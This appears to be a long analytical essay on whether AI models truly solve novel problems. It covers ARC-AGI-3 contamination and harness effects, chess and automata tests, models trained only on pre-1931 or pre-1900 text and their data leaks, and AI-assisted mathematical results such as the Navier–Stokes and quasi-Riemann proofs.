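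The foundation's own staff doubt that the older puzzles are still new to current models. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning until it had practised on millions. A private puzzle would then probably resemble one the model had already done. The staff believe something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not anyone intended it.

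Training a model on the public ARC puzzles isn't cheating, since they exist partly to teach core knowledge. A person who did ARC puzzles every evening for a year would also get better at them, and nobody would say she had memorised the answer to a puzzle whose rule was new to her. But her score would no longer show how she copes with an unfamiliar kind of task, which is what the test was for.

The dispute intensified in July, when Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic had developed the model after the format of the games became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a check by Guanghan Ning, who keeps a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor there too, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor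 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thought this was consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be a fluke, and that Opus 5 also scored lower than its predecessor on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite being far ahead overall.

Astra's results raise a similar doubt. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's broad index of abilities, the same as the model it replaced. If its reasoning had improved across the board, one might expect a higher score, but a broad index may consist mostly of familiar kinds of task, on which better adaptation would make little difference.

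Astra is unlikely to have succeeded by memorising solutions, because it was playing private games with mostly unpublished mechanics. General practice at exploring small puzzle games is a much more likely explanation, and could account for a good part of the gain. There is also a small risk of leaks. The companies have no access to a separate set of 55 games, but the scores in the table don't come from that set.

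Test designers can also keep the kind of task secret. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) uses 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and Epoch AI has not revealed which game it is. The secrecy makes it hard for developers to prepare, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how new the test is.

### Whether memory and money spoil it

The software around a model, often called a harness, can also change its score greatly. In the original set-up for ARC-AGI-3, a model lost its private reasoning after every move and kept only a record of its moves with brief notes. Once the record grew too long, it lost the oldest moves too. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 scored 13.3% on the public games with this set-up, and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarise earlier play.

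Critics said that Astra's 99.9% was therefore due to the harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects software that is built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of it, but accepts general settings that are open to every customer. That distinction seems right, because a person playing the games remembers what she was thinking a minute ago, and letting a model do the same gives it no information about the rules.

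A custom-built software harness developed at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. People who already knew some of the public games had supplied part of the harness's strategy.

The model made 1,024 attempts at a puzzle but could submit only two answers, and nobody told it which attempts were right. It had to choose, presumably by checking which rules fitted the examples or which answers kept coming up. Making so many attempts looks more like a search than an act of understanding, but choosing among them is some evidence of ability, though the model cost more to run than a person would cost to hire for the same puzzle.

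On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's score depended much more on what it could remember than on how long it was set to reason. With its memory intact, it scored 96.7% even with the reasoning setting at "none", although it could presumably still work things out in its visible replies. With the same reasoning setting in the standard set-up, it scored 35.2%.

### Chess positions that nobody would reach

An ARC puzzle is either new or not, at least in principle. Chess positions can be graded more finely by familiarity, because enormous databases record which ones people have played. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) used three sets of 500 positions. Each position in the familiar set had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of masters' games. For the less familiar set, they played ten random legal moves for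 each side and discarded any position found in the database. For the least familiar set, they put both kings and up to ten random pieces per side on random squares.

The models had to name the best move in each chess position. With little or no reasoning allowed, Gemini 3 Flash named an illegal move in 0.2% of familiar positions, 8.2% of less familiar ones and 51.6% of the strangest. Opus 4.6 did so in 2.2%, 17% and 72%. Because the rules of chess are the same in every position, Pleiss and colleagues take the increase in illegal moves as their strongest sign that the models hadn't fully learned the rules.

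Some of Claude's illegal moves were only badly written. Of its 1,500 answers, 216 (14.4%) weren't in valid notation, and it made 456 illegal moves in total, so nearly half of those may have been slips of notation. The overall pattern still held when the researchers read the moves in another notation. The rules can also be harder to apply in a strange position. When a king is in check, most ordinary moves become illegal, and random placement probably puts kings in check far more often than an opening does.

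More reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss in the strangest positions by 65%, although the remaining loss still equalled giving away about a knight on every move. Pleiss and colleagues point out that each token of reasoning brought a smaller relative gain in these positions than in familiar ones, and suggest that reasoning mainly helps models use what they have memorised. I'd put less weight than they do on the relative gain per token.

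The model used about five times as many tokens in the strangest positions. The last few thousand tokens probably help less than the first few thousand in any position.

There are no human scores for these chess positions. Pleiss and colleagues argue that people don't start breaking the rules when a position is odd, which is surely true of decent players with time to look. But people's skill does depend on familiarity in other ways. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon found that masters remembered positions from real games far better than beginners did, but lost almost all of that advantage when the pieces were placed at random.

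### One more constraint

In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) asked models to design finite automata, simple machines that read a string one letter at a time and then accept or reject it. The machine's only memory is its current state, which is one of a fixed number. A textbook exercise is to design a machine that accepts strings of a's and b's whose third-to-last letter is a. The machine has to store the last three letters, so it needs 2³ = 8 states.

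The researchers altered this exercise so that the fourth-to-last letter must be "a" and "bb" may not appear anywhere before an "a". GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast all solved the textbook version but failed the new one.

The new exercise is also longer, which makes the result less clear-cut than it looks. Counting the combinations the machine must tell apart shows that it needs 17 states, more than twice as many as before. The researchers class their computer-generated problems as medium at 6 to 12 states and hard at 13 or more, so by that scale the change turned a medium problem into a hard one.

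The full test had 90 problems from public sources and 180 new ones. The researchers composed 60 of the new ones by hand and looked for them in textbooks, code repositories and the top 100 search results. For the other 120, they generated random machines and derived a description of the strings each one accepts. The models got 84% to 90% of the public problems right, but only 21% to 59% of the new ones when asked directly. With hints, the models fixed small mistakes but often didn't fix a badly designed machine.

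None of these requires a new idea to solve. Textbooks give mechanical procedures for turning such a description into a machine, and a model that could run code could carry out these procedures exactly. The models therefore seem to fail at following a long procedure without losing track, and at combining conditions they could handle separately. They date from late 2025, and the ARC scores suggest that newer models would do better.

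### Physics that isn't true

Inventing a law of nature makes a task novel in a different way, because the familiar answer is available but wrong. In July 2026 researchers reported a test in which models had to infer the laws of an unfamiliar world, write them down, use them to make predictions and then review their own work. Each stage used a fresh session. In one world, force equaled mass times velocity. Another followed Aristotle's mechanics, and the third, Decay World, had invented laws in four areas of physics.

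The first law, that force equals mass times velocity, is easy to state but also easy to forget. Suppose someone pushes a cart from rest with a steady force, then does it again for twice as long. Under this law, the cart moves at a constant speed and goes twice as far the second time. In Newton's physics, it speeds up throughout and goes four times as far. Someone who slips back into Newton's physics will still correctly say that the cart goes further, but will get the distance wrong.

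The models often made this kind of mistake in Decay World, where they fell back on standard physics and calculated the wrong ratio. They almost never predicted the wrong direction of change. Together, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 6 of 15 trials in the first world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none in Decay World. When a trial contained an earlier error, the model failed to report it in its own review at least two-thirds of the time.

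The models did equally well with Aristotle's mechanics and in a newly invented world. Historians have written about Aristotle's mechanics at length, so the models should have done better there if performance depended mainly on how much existing text covers a subject. However, with only 15 trials in each, a fairly large difference could have gone unnoticed. The results may also already be out of date, since Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also scored below 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, which their successors have since almost completed.

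People make such mistakes too. Physics teachers often see the reverse mistake, in which students who have learned Newton's laws still answer as if a moving object needed a constant push.

### Distance from the familiar, or length

A fall in performance on unfamiliar tasks fits the coverage view. But most of these tests make tasks longer as well as less familiar, and almost any solver does worse on longer tasks because there are more chances to make a mistake.

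A rough calculation shows how much length alone might explain in the automaton test. Suppose that the public problems need eight states on average, that a model gets 87% of them right, and that errors are equally likely in every part of a machine. Its success rate on a machine with n states would then be

0.87^(n/8).

For 17 states that gives 74%. The rate would fall to 59%, the best result on the new problems, for machines with about 30 states, and to 21%, the worst result, for machines with about 90. Length could therefore explain much of the best model's drop, but probably not all of the worst model's. Determining how much it explains would require the machines' actual sizes.

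In chess the model always names one move, so the length of the answer stays the same, and the rise in illegal moves is better evidence that distance from the training text matters. But the strange positions are also harder to read. Pleiss and colleagues suggest testing rare positions that could occur in a real game and that match familiar ones in material and number of legal moves. This would make it much easier to distinguish the effect of distance from the effect of harder positions.

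The physics errors are the best evidence that familiar material interferes. A long calculation can go wrong in any way, so length doesn't explain why the wrong answers repeatedly match those given by Newton's laws.

ARC is the only one of these tests with a long record of results for both people and successive models. People find the later versions harder too. They took ten times as long on the second version as on the first, and the average tester scored about half on the public games of the third. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell much more steeply, from 94.5% on the first version to 78.1% on the second and 5.8% on the third, but GPT-6.2's score did not fall. The cause of the models' collapse on unfamiliar games in the spring of 2026 is therefore not common to all fixed models.

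### Familiar parts under a new surface

Each of these tests combines familiar parts into a new task. In the ARC games this is deliberate, because their designers wanted to include only objects, shapes, simple physics and the idea that some things pursue goals. The chess positions use ordinary chess rules, the automata use textbook methods, and even the invented physics uses ordinary algebra.

Testing a model on a programming language with little published code has the same limitation. Someone who knows Python can usually manage an obscure language with a manual, because loops, conditions and variables work in much the same way. A model that succeeds has applied a skill it already had in a new notation, which is useful but isn't the same as inventing loops. If it fails, it may still understand loops and only have trouble with the notation.

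The leading models can now build new methods on the spot in games that people also have to work out from scratch. Chollet once doubted that they could do this. A defender of the coverage argument can still say that the models only recombined what they had, but they would be conceding that recombination can do a great deal.

Byrnes's objection is harder to test this way. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. People who finished a game typically took about eight minutes, which is too short to test the weeks of cumulative learning Byrnes has in mind.

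## Models trained only on old text

The designers of the ARC games tried to leave out anything a model might recognise, but they couldn't compare their games with everything in its training text. Another way to get new tasks is to train a model only on text written before a known date. The model can't have copied anything people worked out after that date, unless later text leaked into its training data.

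Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known test of this kind. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he suggested training a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it found general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915 (张, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*). Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying, "If that is possible, that would be AGI", or artificial general intelligence. In an earlier interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, he said that systems could play Go at world-champion level and asked whether a system could have invented the game.

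By 1911 physicists had special relativity, and Einstein had realised that someone in a closed lift can't tell gravity from steady acceleration. Mathematicians knew how to describe curved spaces. The model would therefore start with many of the parts of general relativity but would have to work out that they belonged together. Much of this work was in German, so a model trained only on English would miss a good deal of it.

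Several groups have trained models from scratch on old text because simpler methods may let a model use later knowledge. Telling a current model to forget everything after 1911 would be far cheaper, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such instructions don't reliably remove that knowledge. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead restate famous discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms. A model might still recognise the discovery, much as a reader can recognise *Romeo and Juliet* with the names changed.

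### Python for a model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They chose that cutoff because works that old are out of copyright in the United States.

Python appeared in 1991, after the models' training text was written, so researchers used it to test whether old-text models could learn something new from their context. They showed the models a few randomly chosen Python functions, then set short exercises from a standard programming test. An exercise counted as solved if any of a model's 100 attempts worked. The old-text models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, which contains plenty of code, but they improved slowly and steadily with more training.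 Their correct answers were all either one-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to a program in the context.

The most interesting success was with a Caesar cipher, the kind Chollet mentioned. The exercise included a function that encodes text with a shift of five, turning "bell" into "gjqq", and asked for a function to undo it. If p is a letter's position, counting from 0 to 25, the two functions are

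encode: (p + 5) mod 26

decode: (p − 5) mod 26.

The model copied the encoder and changed one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but chance could also explain it. The copied line has only three plus or minus signs, so a model that flipped one at random would be right a third of the time and would almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts. Knowing how many of the attempts were right would help distinguish between the two explanations.

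A slightly harder cipher would be a better test. If the encoder computes (3p + 5) mod 26, the decoder has to subtract 5 and then multiply by 9, rather than just change a sign. This works because 9 × 3 = 27, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 26. Mathematicians knew this long before 1930, so the model's training text could have contained everything it needed except the notation.

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the web. The twin did better on average on standard tests. About half of its lead on knowledge questions disappeared when the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, and the two models were similar at basic language and number tasks. As the coverage view predicts, a model's training text has a large effect on what it can do. The few Python successes show little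 more than that training text isn't the whole explanation.

### Surprise at later events

The researchers also measured how surprising the model found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. The measure is

−log₂ P(description) / (length in bytes),

where P is the probability the model gives the text. A small difference matters a lot. If one 100-byte description scores 0.2 higher than another, the model considers it 2²⁰, or about a million, times less likely.

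Surprise rose for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found a similar rise in several old-text models, including their own TypewriterLM, while a modern model's surprise stayed roughly flat. The rise is good evidence that the cutoffs mostly kept later text out of the training data, but much weaker evidence about foresight, because some of the surprise must come from unfamiliar words. A model might assign a low probability to any sentence about a spacecraft even if it had correctly predicted that people would reach the Moon.

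### Physics from before 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, came closer to Hassabis's test with Machina Mirabilis (2026). He first trained his model, GPT-1900, which has 3.3 billion weights, on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. According to its model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he then trained it on physics texts, followed by physics questions with answers. Finally, he used reinforcement learning to reward it for explaining observations that 19th-century physics couldn't explain.

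One of these was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light is a continuous wave, brighter light should throw them out with more energy. In fact, brighter light releases more electrons, but their greatest energy depends on the light's colour. Einstein explained this in 1905 by supposing that light of frequency f delivers energy in packets of size hf, where h is a constant. An electron that needs energy W to escape then leaves with at most

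E = hf − W.

The model's best reported answer was that light breaks up into many independent pulses. 张 considers this close to the idea of light quanta. The answer is striking, but it leaves out the link between energy and colour that explains the experiment. The idea of pulses wasn't new either. Newton had thought that light was made of particles, and in the 1890s the physicist George Stokes explained X-rays as separate pulses in the ether. The model's training text may well have included both ideas.

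Hla also gave the model evidence bearing on relativity, including the lift thought experiment. Most answers failed. The worst were plausible-sounding physics in the style of the period, with no sign that the model had understood how the observations were related.

According to the model card, the model scored 0.58 in physics and a later version did better, but the card has no explanation of what a perfect score would mean. The card labels the chosen stage of training "peak eval", so Hla apparently kept the version that scored best. Picking the best of many versions tends to inflate the score, because some will score well by chance.

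GPT-1900 was also a weak model. Luo and colleagues tested its base version on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's ARC. It got 36.7% of the easier questions right and 23.9% of the harder ones, where guessing among four options would get about 25%. Some of the wording was probably too modern for it, and the later physics training may have improved it. Even so, a model that struggles with school science is unlikely to discover relativity, whatever the limits of language models in general.

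### Hints from modern models

Training an old-text model to answer questions usually involves a modern model, which has been trained on later text. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that modern models had written freely. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge their model's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold conversations with it. They acknowledge that this shaped the model's behaviour. After this process, an earlier version wrote in lists, like a website.

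A judge that scores a model's answers can pass on knowledge without writing any text. For example, a judge that knows quantum theory could single out one answer from 1,024 (2¹⁰) by choosing the better half of the remaining answers ten times. Hla's model card doesn't specify who or what scored the physics answers during training, but any person or program able to reward a good explanation of the photoelectric effect needed some standard for a good explanation, and training pushed the model towards that standard. The Python results are much less open to this problem, because a computer can check a program by running it.

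Luo and colleagues reduced the problem by limiting TypewriterLM's training answers to words from a passage written before 1914 and a short list of common words such as "the". Claude still wrote the first 1,000 questions, which people then checked. The restriction also had a drawback, because in one comparison a modern model preferred GPT-1900's answers to those of either version of TypewriterLM.

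The choice of evidence is also a hint. Physics in 1899 had many unexplained results, most of which turned out to have ordinary explanations. Someone who gives a model the photoelectric effect and says that existing physics can't explain it has already picked out a result that matters. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can’t jump* that this part is the hardest. He thinks a language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but could not arrive at the assumptions. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, he does expect models to choose well among known explanations, as a doctor does when making a diagnosis. He denies that they can invent a cause for which no text provides a template. A model that Hla had already told about the lift would therefore be a poor counterexample, even if it had succeeded.

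*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general version of Hassabis's idea, in which an AI system tries to rediscover known breakthroughs. People can tell the system when an experiment would have been impossible at the time. If the system has to decide which experiments to request, the experimenters reveal less about the answer, though they still choose the breakthrough.

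### Later text that slips in

Old documents often contain newer material, such as a modern introduction or a library's notes, and some have the wrong date. An earlier version of talkie could produce the names of the American president in 1936 and some of his laws. The released version contains some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

Luo and colleagues tested several models on 1,744 historical events. Under their more lenient marking, the version of talkie that follows instructions could explain 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. The second figure understates the leak, because the model doesn't remember everything it has read. If it recalled leaked events as readily as older ones, its training text would contain about

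0.9 / 53.3 ≈ 1.7%

of the later events. This is only a rough estimate. Some of the passes may be lucky guesses, while an event that appears in a single leaked document would be harder to recall than a famous old one.

They traced two leaks in their own model, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way libraries date journals and other series. Catalogues sometimes list a volume under the year its series began, so a filter that relies on that date lets in much later volumes. This is especially worrying for physics, because physicists publish in long-running journals. A few stray volumes from the 1920s could contain a full account of general relativity.

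Leaked text about Roosevelt hardly matters when testing a model on Python, but a single leaked footnote could spoil the result of Hassabis's test. Outsiders need the training text to check for such a leak. Luo and colleagues have released theirs. Talkie's developers had not done so when the model came out, though Willison hoped they would.

### Too little to read

Nearly all text from before 1931 has to be scanned from paper, and the scanning software makes mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary scans was only 30% as efficient as training on versions that people had typed out. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer software reads old pages more accurately, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which is worse than a misspelling when the model is supposed to learn only from old text. Scanning errors probably damage equations more than prose, since a single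 wrong symbol can make an equation useless.

Even a perfect copy of the available text would be small by current standards. Large modern training sets are roughly 40 to 400 times the size of talkie's. Talkie's makers estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. They planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but in September *Time Machine Experiments* still listed talkie among the largest models of its kind. In October, Wilkowski (2026) wrote in *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?* that there wasn't enough usable historical text to build really large historical models.

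GPT-3 couldn't solve even the first ARC puzzles, so if a model trained only on old text were about as capable as GPT-3 and failed, we could infer little from that about what a current model could do with the same evidence.

The shortage of text is a weak excuse, however, if these models learn as people do. Someone who read 300 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about a billion words in 20 years. The model talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens, or perhaps 200 billion words, which is nearly 200 times as much. Einstein needed far less text, although he could also learn by seeing and handling things and by talking to colleagues.

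The models' training in conversation may hide some of what they know. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found that talkie struggled even to fill gaps in passages, apparently because the format was too complicated for it. It did better at writing its own passages, beating GPT-4o and the other models with published weights. A model could likewise answer a physics question badly because it hasn't properly understood the instructions.

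Researchers could avoid the shortage by using modern text and holding back a single idea, as Byrnes suggested for linear algebra. *Nothing from Something* (2026) tries this with the number zero in small models similar to GPT-2. Training on language first could help the models learn zero faster, but that isn't the same as producing the idea unprompted. Holding back an idea completely is also difficult, and ordinary words such as "nothing" may have helped the models.

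### Results that would count

A failure would support the coverage view only if the model were good at the physics of its own time. Researchers could test it on problems that physicists solved shortly before the training cutoff, and on problems of similar difficulty solved shortly after. If it solved 80% of the earlier problems and 5% of the later ones, that would be strong evidence that it depended on existing solutions. Scores of 80% and 75% would be strong evidence that it didn't. GPT-1900's failures can't settle whether it depended on existing solutions, because it may not have been able to solve the earlier problems either.

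The kind of later idea a model finds matters for the view that intelligence is recombination. Levine and colleagues suggest testing models on Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which defined an abstract computing machine. Engineers had been building rotors and engines for years, so a model that produced something like Sikorsky's design might only have found a good combination of existing parts. Turing's machine is harder to describe that way. If larger and larger models kept finding inventions like the helicopter but never anything like Turing's machine, Heninger's claim that some ideas lie beyond recombination would look much stronger. If they found both, Goedecke could reasonably say that there was never a boundary between the two kinds of idea.

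If a model rediscovered general relativity from evidence it had selected itself, that would refute Zahavy, provided nobody found that later physics had leaked into its training text. It wouldn't quite refute Byrnes, who doubts that a fixed model can keep building new ideas on other new ideas. To do that, the model would have to use its own theory, with only its notes to help it, to work out something like black holes or the expansion of the universe, which took physicists decades. If it found the equations but made no further progress with them, the result would favor Byrnes.

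## Open problems solved by AI

Models trained only on old text have been too weak to discover much, so they reveal little about how the strongest models handle new tasks. Open problems are a better test of the strongest models. If nobody has published a solution, a model can't copy one, so a correct proof is evidence that it doesn't just rely on stored answers. But a problem that people think is open may already have a published solution they don't know about.

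### Solutions that people had overlooked

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left more than a thousand of them. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained the answers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, objected that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and Weil deleted the announcement.

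Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it is also to be expected if the coverage argument is right. The episode supports Ruthenis's point that people have a poor idea of what the training text contains, since even the person who maintains the list had missed these answers.

A similar case in January 2026 involved proofs that a model had written itself. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) recounts that GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems and that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, translated the proofs into Lean, which lets a computer check that every step is correct but not whether the problem had already been solved. One of them, number 397, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Number 728 was still open, but it was minor and known methods were enough to solve it.

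Famous problems are less likely to have overlooked solutions. A solution to a minor Erdős problem could go unnoticed in an old journal for decades, but hundreds of specialists would have known about a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. Another safeguard is to use new problems. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas, or intermediate results, from their current research. Experts judged about five of the solutions by an internal OpenAI model to be correct, and most assessors accepted six by Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system. These were small results, but the models could hardly have solved half of them by looking them up.

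### Points, maps and tables

The first result to cause a stir answered a question about distances. Put n points on a sheet of paper and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. How large can the count be? A square grid does well if the unit is chosen cleverly. Since

65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7²,

a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65 steps. At a distance of √1105 steps it has 32. Bigger grids allow even more, but the count still grows more slowly than n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better.

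An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. It used number fields, which are richer number systems than the one behind the square grid, to build arrangements that exceed n^(1+δ) for some fixed δ. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and wrote an explanation. According to Liu, many mathematicians think the result deserves a top journal because its method is so novel. Anthropic reported days later that Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof.

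In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, disproved the Jacobian conjecture with Claude Fable 5. Roughly, the conjecture is that a polynomial map that stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere never sends two different points to the same place. Alpöge and Claude found a three-dimensional counterexample, which other people verified within a day in Isabelle, a proof checker. Experts care most about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

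In August, Alpöge and two colleagues used Claude to find Hadamard matrices of the twelve sizes below 2,000 for which none was known. These are square tables of +1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. Although the 668-row table was hard to find, anyone with a computer can check it almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

### Who did what on Navier–Stokes

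The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made them the subject of one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The problem is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with the speed at some point growing without limit in a finite time. Under the official wording, someone can win by proving either that flows always stay smooth when no outside force acts on them or that a flow can break down under a smooth force.

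Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa supplied the strategy behind the solution. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains it in outline. Write the equation as N(u) = f, where u is the flow and f the force needed to produce it. Starting with a flow u₁, add a finer ripple u₂ chosen so that

N(u₁ + u₂) − N(u₁) ≈ 0.

The ripple makes the flow more violent but barely changes the force. Adding ripples at ever finer scales can make the flow break down. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the difficulty was that the small changes to the force could add up to one that wasn't smooth.

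Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, used models from several companies to overcome this for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. They had a proof checked in Lean by 22 August and released it on 7 September. The next day OpenAI announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes equations.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began work on the problem on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. Its researchers gave different groups of agents different versions of the question, along with some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem with no external force in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and passed the best ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000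 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to formalise it in Lean.

Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had benefited from his and Alpöge's work, much of which they had done with OpenAI's tools. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) notes that he also said he didn't know whether the company had used their data. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. OpenAI also stresses that its proofs differ from the pair's. The difference is clearest for Euler, where even the theorems are different. For Navier–Stokes, Scientific American reported that OpenAI's method was similar to the pair's.

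Most of the credit is clear. The strategy came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Alpöge and Buckmaster got the result first for the forced Euler equations, as OpenAI acknowledges, and OpenAI's agents got it first for forced Navier–Stokes. It is not known whether Alpöge and Buckmaster's sessions influenced the model. The system also wasn't strictly a fixed model, because OpenAI was still training it and switched the agents to a newer version partway through.

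Liu finds the forced problem much less interesting than the unforced one. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge proved, again with heavy use of AI, that a flow can break down with no outside force. Their Lean library for this proof has about 600,000 lines.

### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 families of results. An internal OpenAI model wrote the manuscripts after attempting about 4,000 problems. People chose what to release, but the manuscripts have no human authors. About half were unverified at first. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen.

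These numbers give a rough idea of how often the model succeeds when coverage is close to zero. If each family answers one of the attempted problems, it solved about

372 / 4,000 ≈ 9%.

Counting only the verified half would lower this figure to about 5%. In February, Aletheia solved four open problems on its own in a study of 700 Erdős problems, or 0.6%. The two rates don't measure progress, because the problems were different and each rate depends on how hard the chosen problems were. But a model that could only retrieve existing solutions should have solved none, except problems whose solutions people had overlooked.

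In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) looked for new ideas in 38 of the families. The model often applied an established theorem in an unexpected setting, such as using a 2009 result about computer circuits on a question about patterns in whole numbers. Some techniques seemed to have no precedent, including one in a proof that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Xie also used a lemma from one manuscript to prove a new theorem about circuits, so at least one of the model's tools was useful outside its original proof. But Xie relied on AI readings of the manuscripts to judge what was new, and found no new theory on the scale of the great ones of the last century.

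### Inside the quasi-Riemann proof

The October release also contained a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and specialists have studied this one closely enough to say where its parts came from. It concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

extended to complex numbers s. The points where it equals zero control how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis puts every zero that matters on the line where the real part of s is 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis asks for much less, only that no zeros lie to the right of some fixed line short of 1. Nobody had been able to prove this for any line. One of OpenAI's manuscripts puts the line at 7/8.

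A zero of ζ would make 1/ζ infinite, so it is enough to show that 1/ζ stays finite to the right of the line. It has a formula of its own,

1/ζ(s) = Σ μ(n)/nˢ,

where μ(n) is 0 if a square above 1 divides n, and otherwise +1 or −1 depending on whether n has an even or odd number of prime factors. So μ(6) = +1, μ(30) = −1 and μ(12) = 0. The formula gives a finite answer if the plus and minus signs nearly cancel. For a line at 7/8, the first x values of μ should add up to no more than roughly x^(7/8). For the first hundred million numbers, that allows a total of around ten million. The full Riemann hypothesis allows only about ten thousand, much like the result of tossing a coin for each sign.

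Xie's summary of the argument describes four steps. The first is to multiply the terms by *sextic residue symbols*, which turn remainders into rotations. For example, successive powers of 3 leave remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1 when divided by 7, which covers every nonzero remainder. A sextic symbol turns the k-th of these into a rotation by k sixths of a full turn. Multiplying by these symbols replaces one difficult sum with a family of related sums, and number theorists are often better at controlling the average of a family than any one member.

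It then applies Poisson summation, a classical way to exchange a sum over numbers for a sum over frequencies. In this exchange the signs of μ merge with other terms to produce *cubic Gauss sums*, which add up waves whose positions depend on cubes. For 7, the cubes of 0 to 6 leave remainders 0, 1, 1, 6, 1, 6 and 6, and the sum is

1 + 6 cos(2π/7) ≈ 4.74.

The mathematicians Tomio Kubota and Samuel Patterson had found a hidden symmetry in cubic Gauss sums, which look erratic, decades earlier. The proof uses this symmetry to move from the sextic family, which has too few members to average well, to a family based on squares. Mathematicians had already proved that the terms in this second family cancel on average about as well as random signs do.

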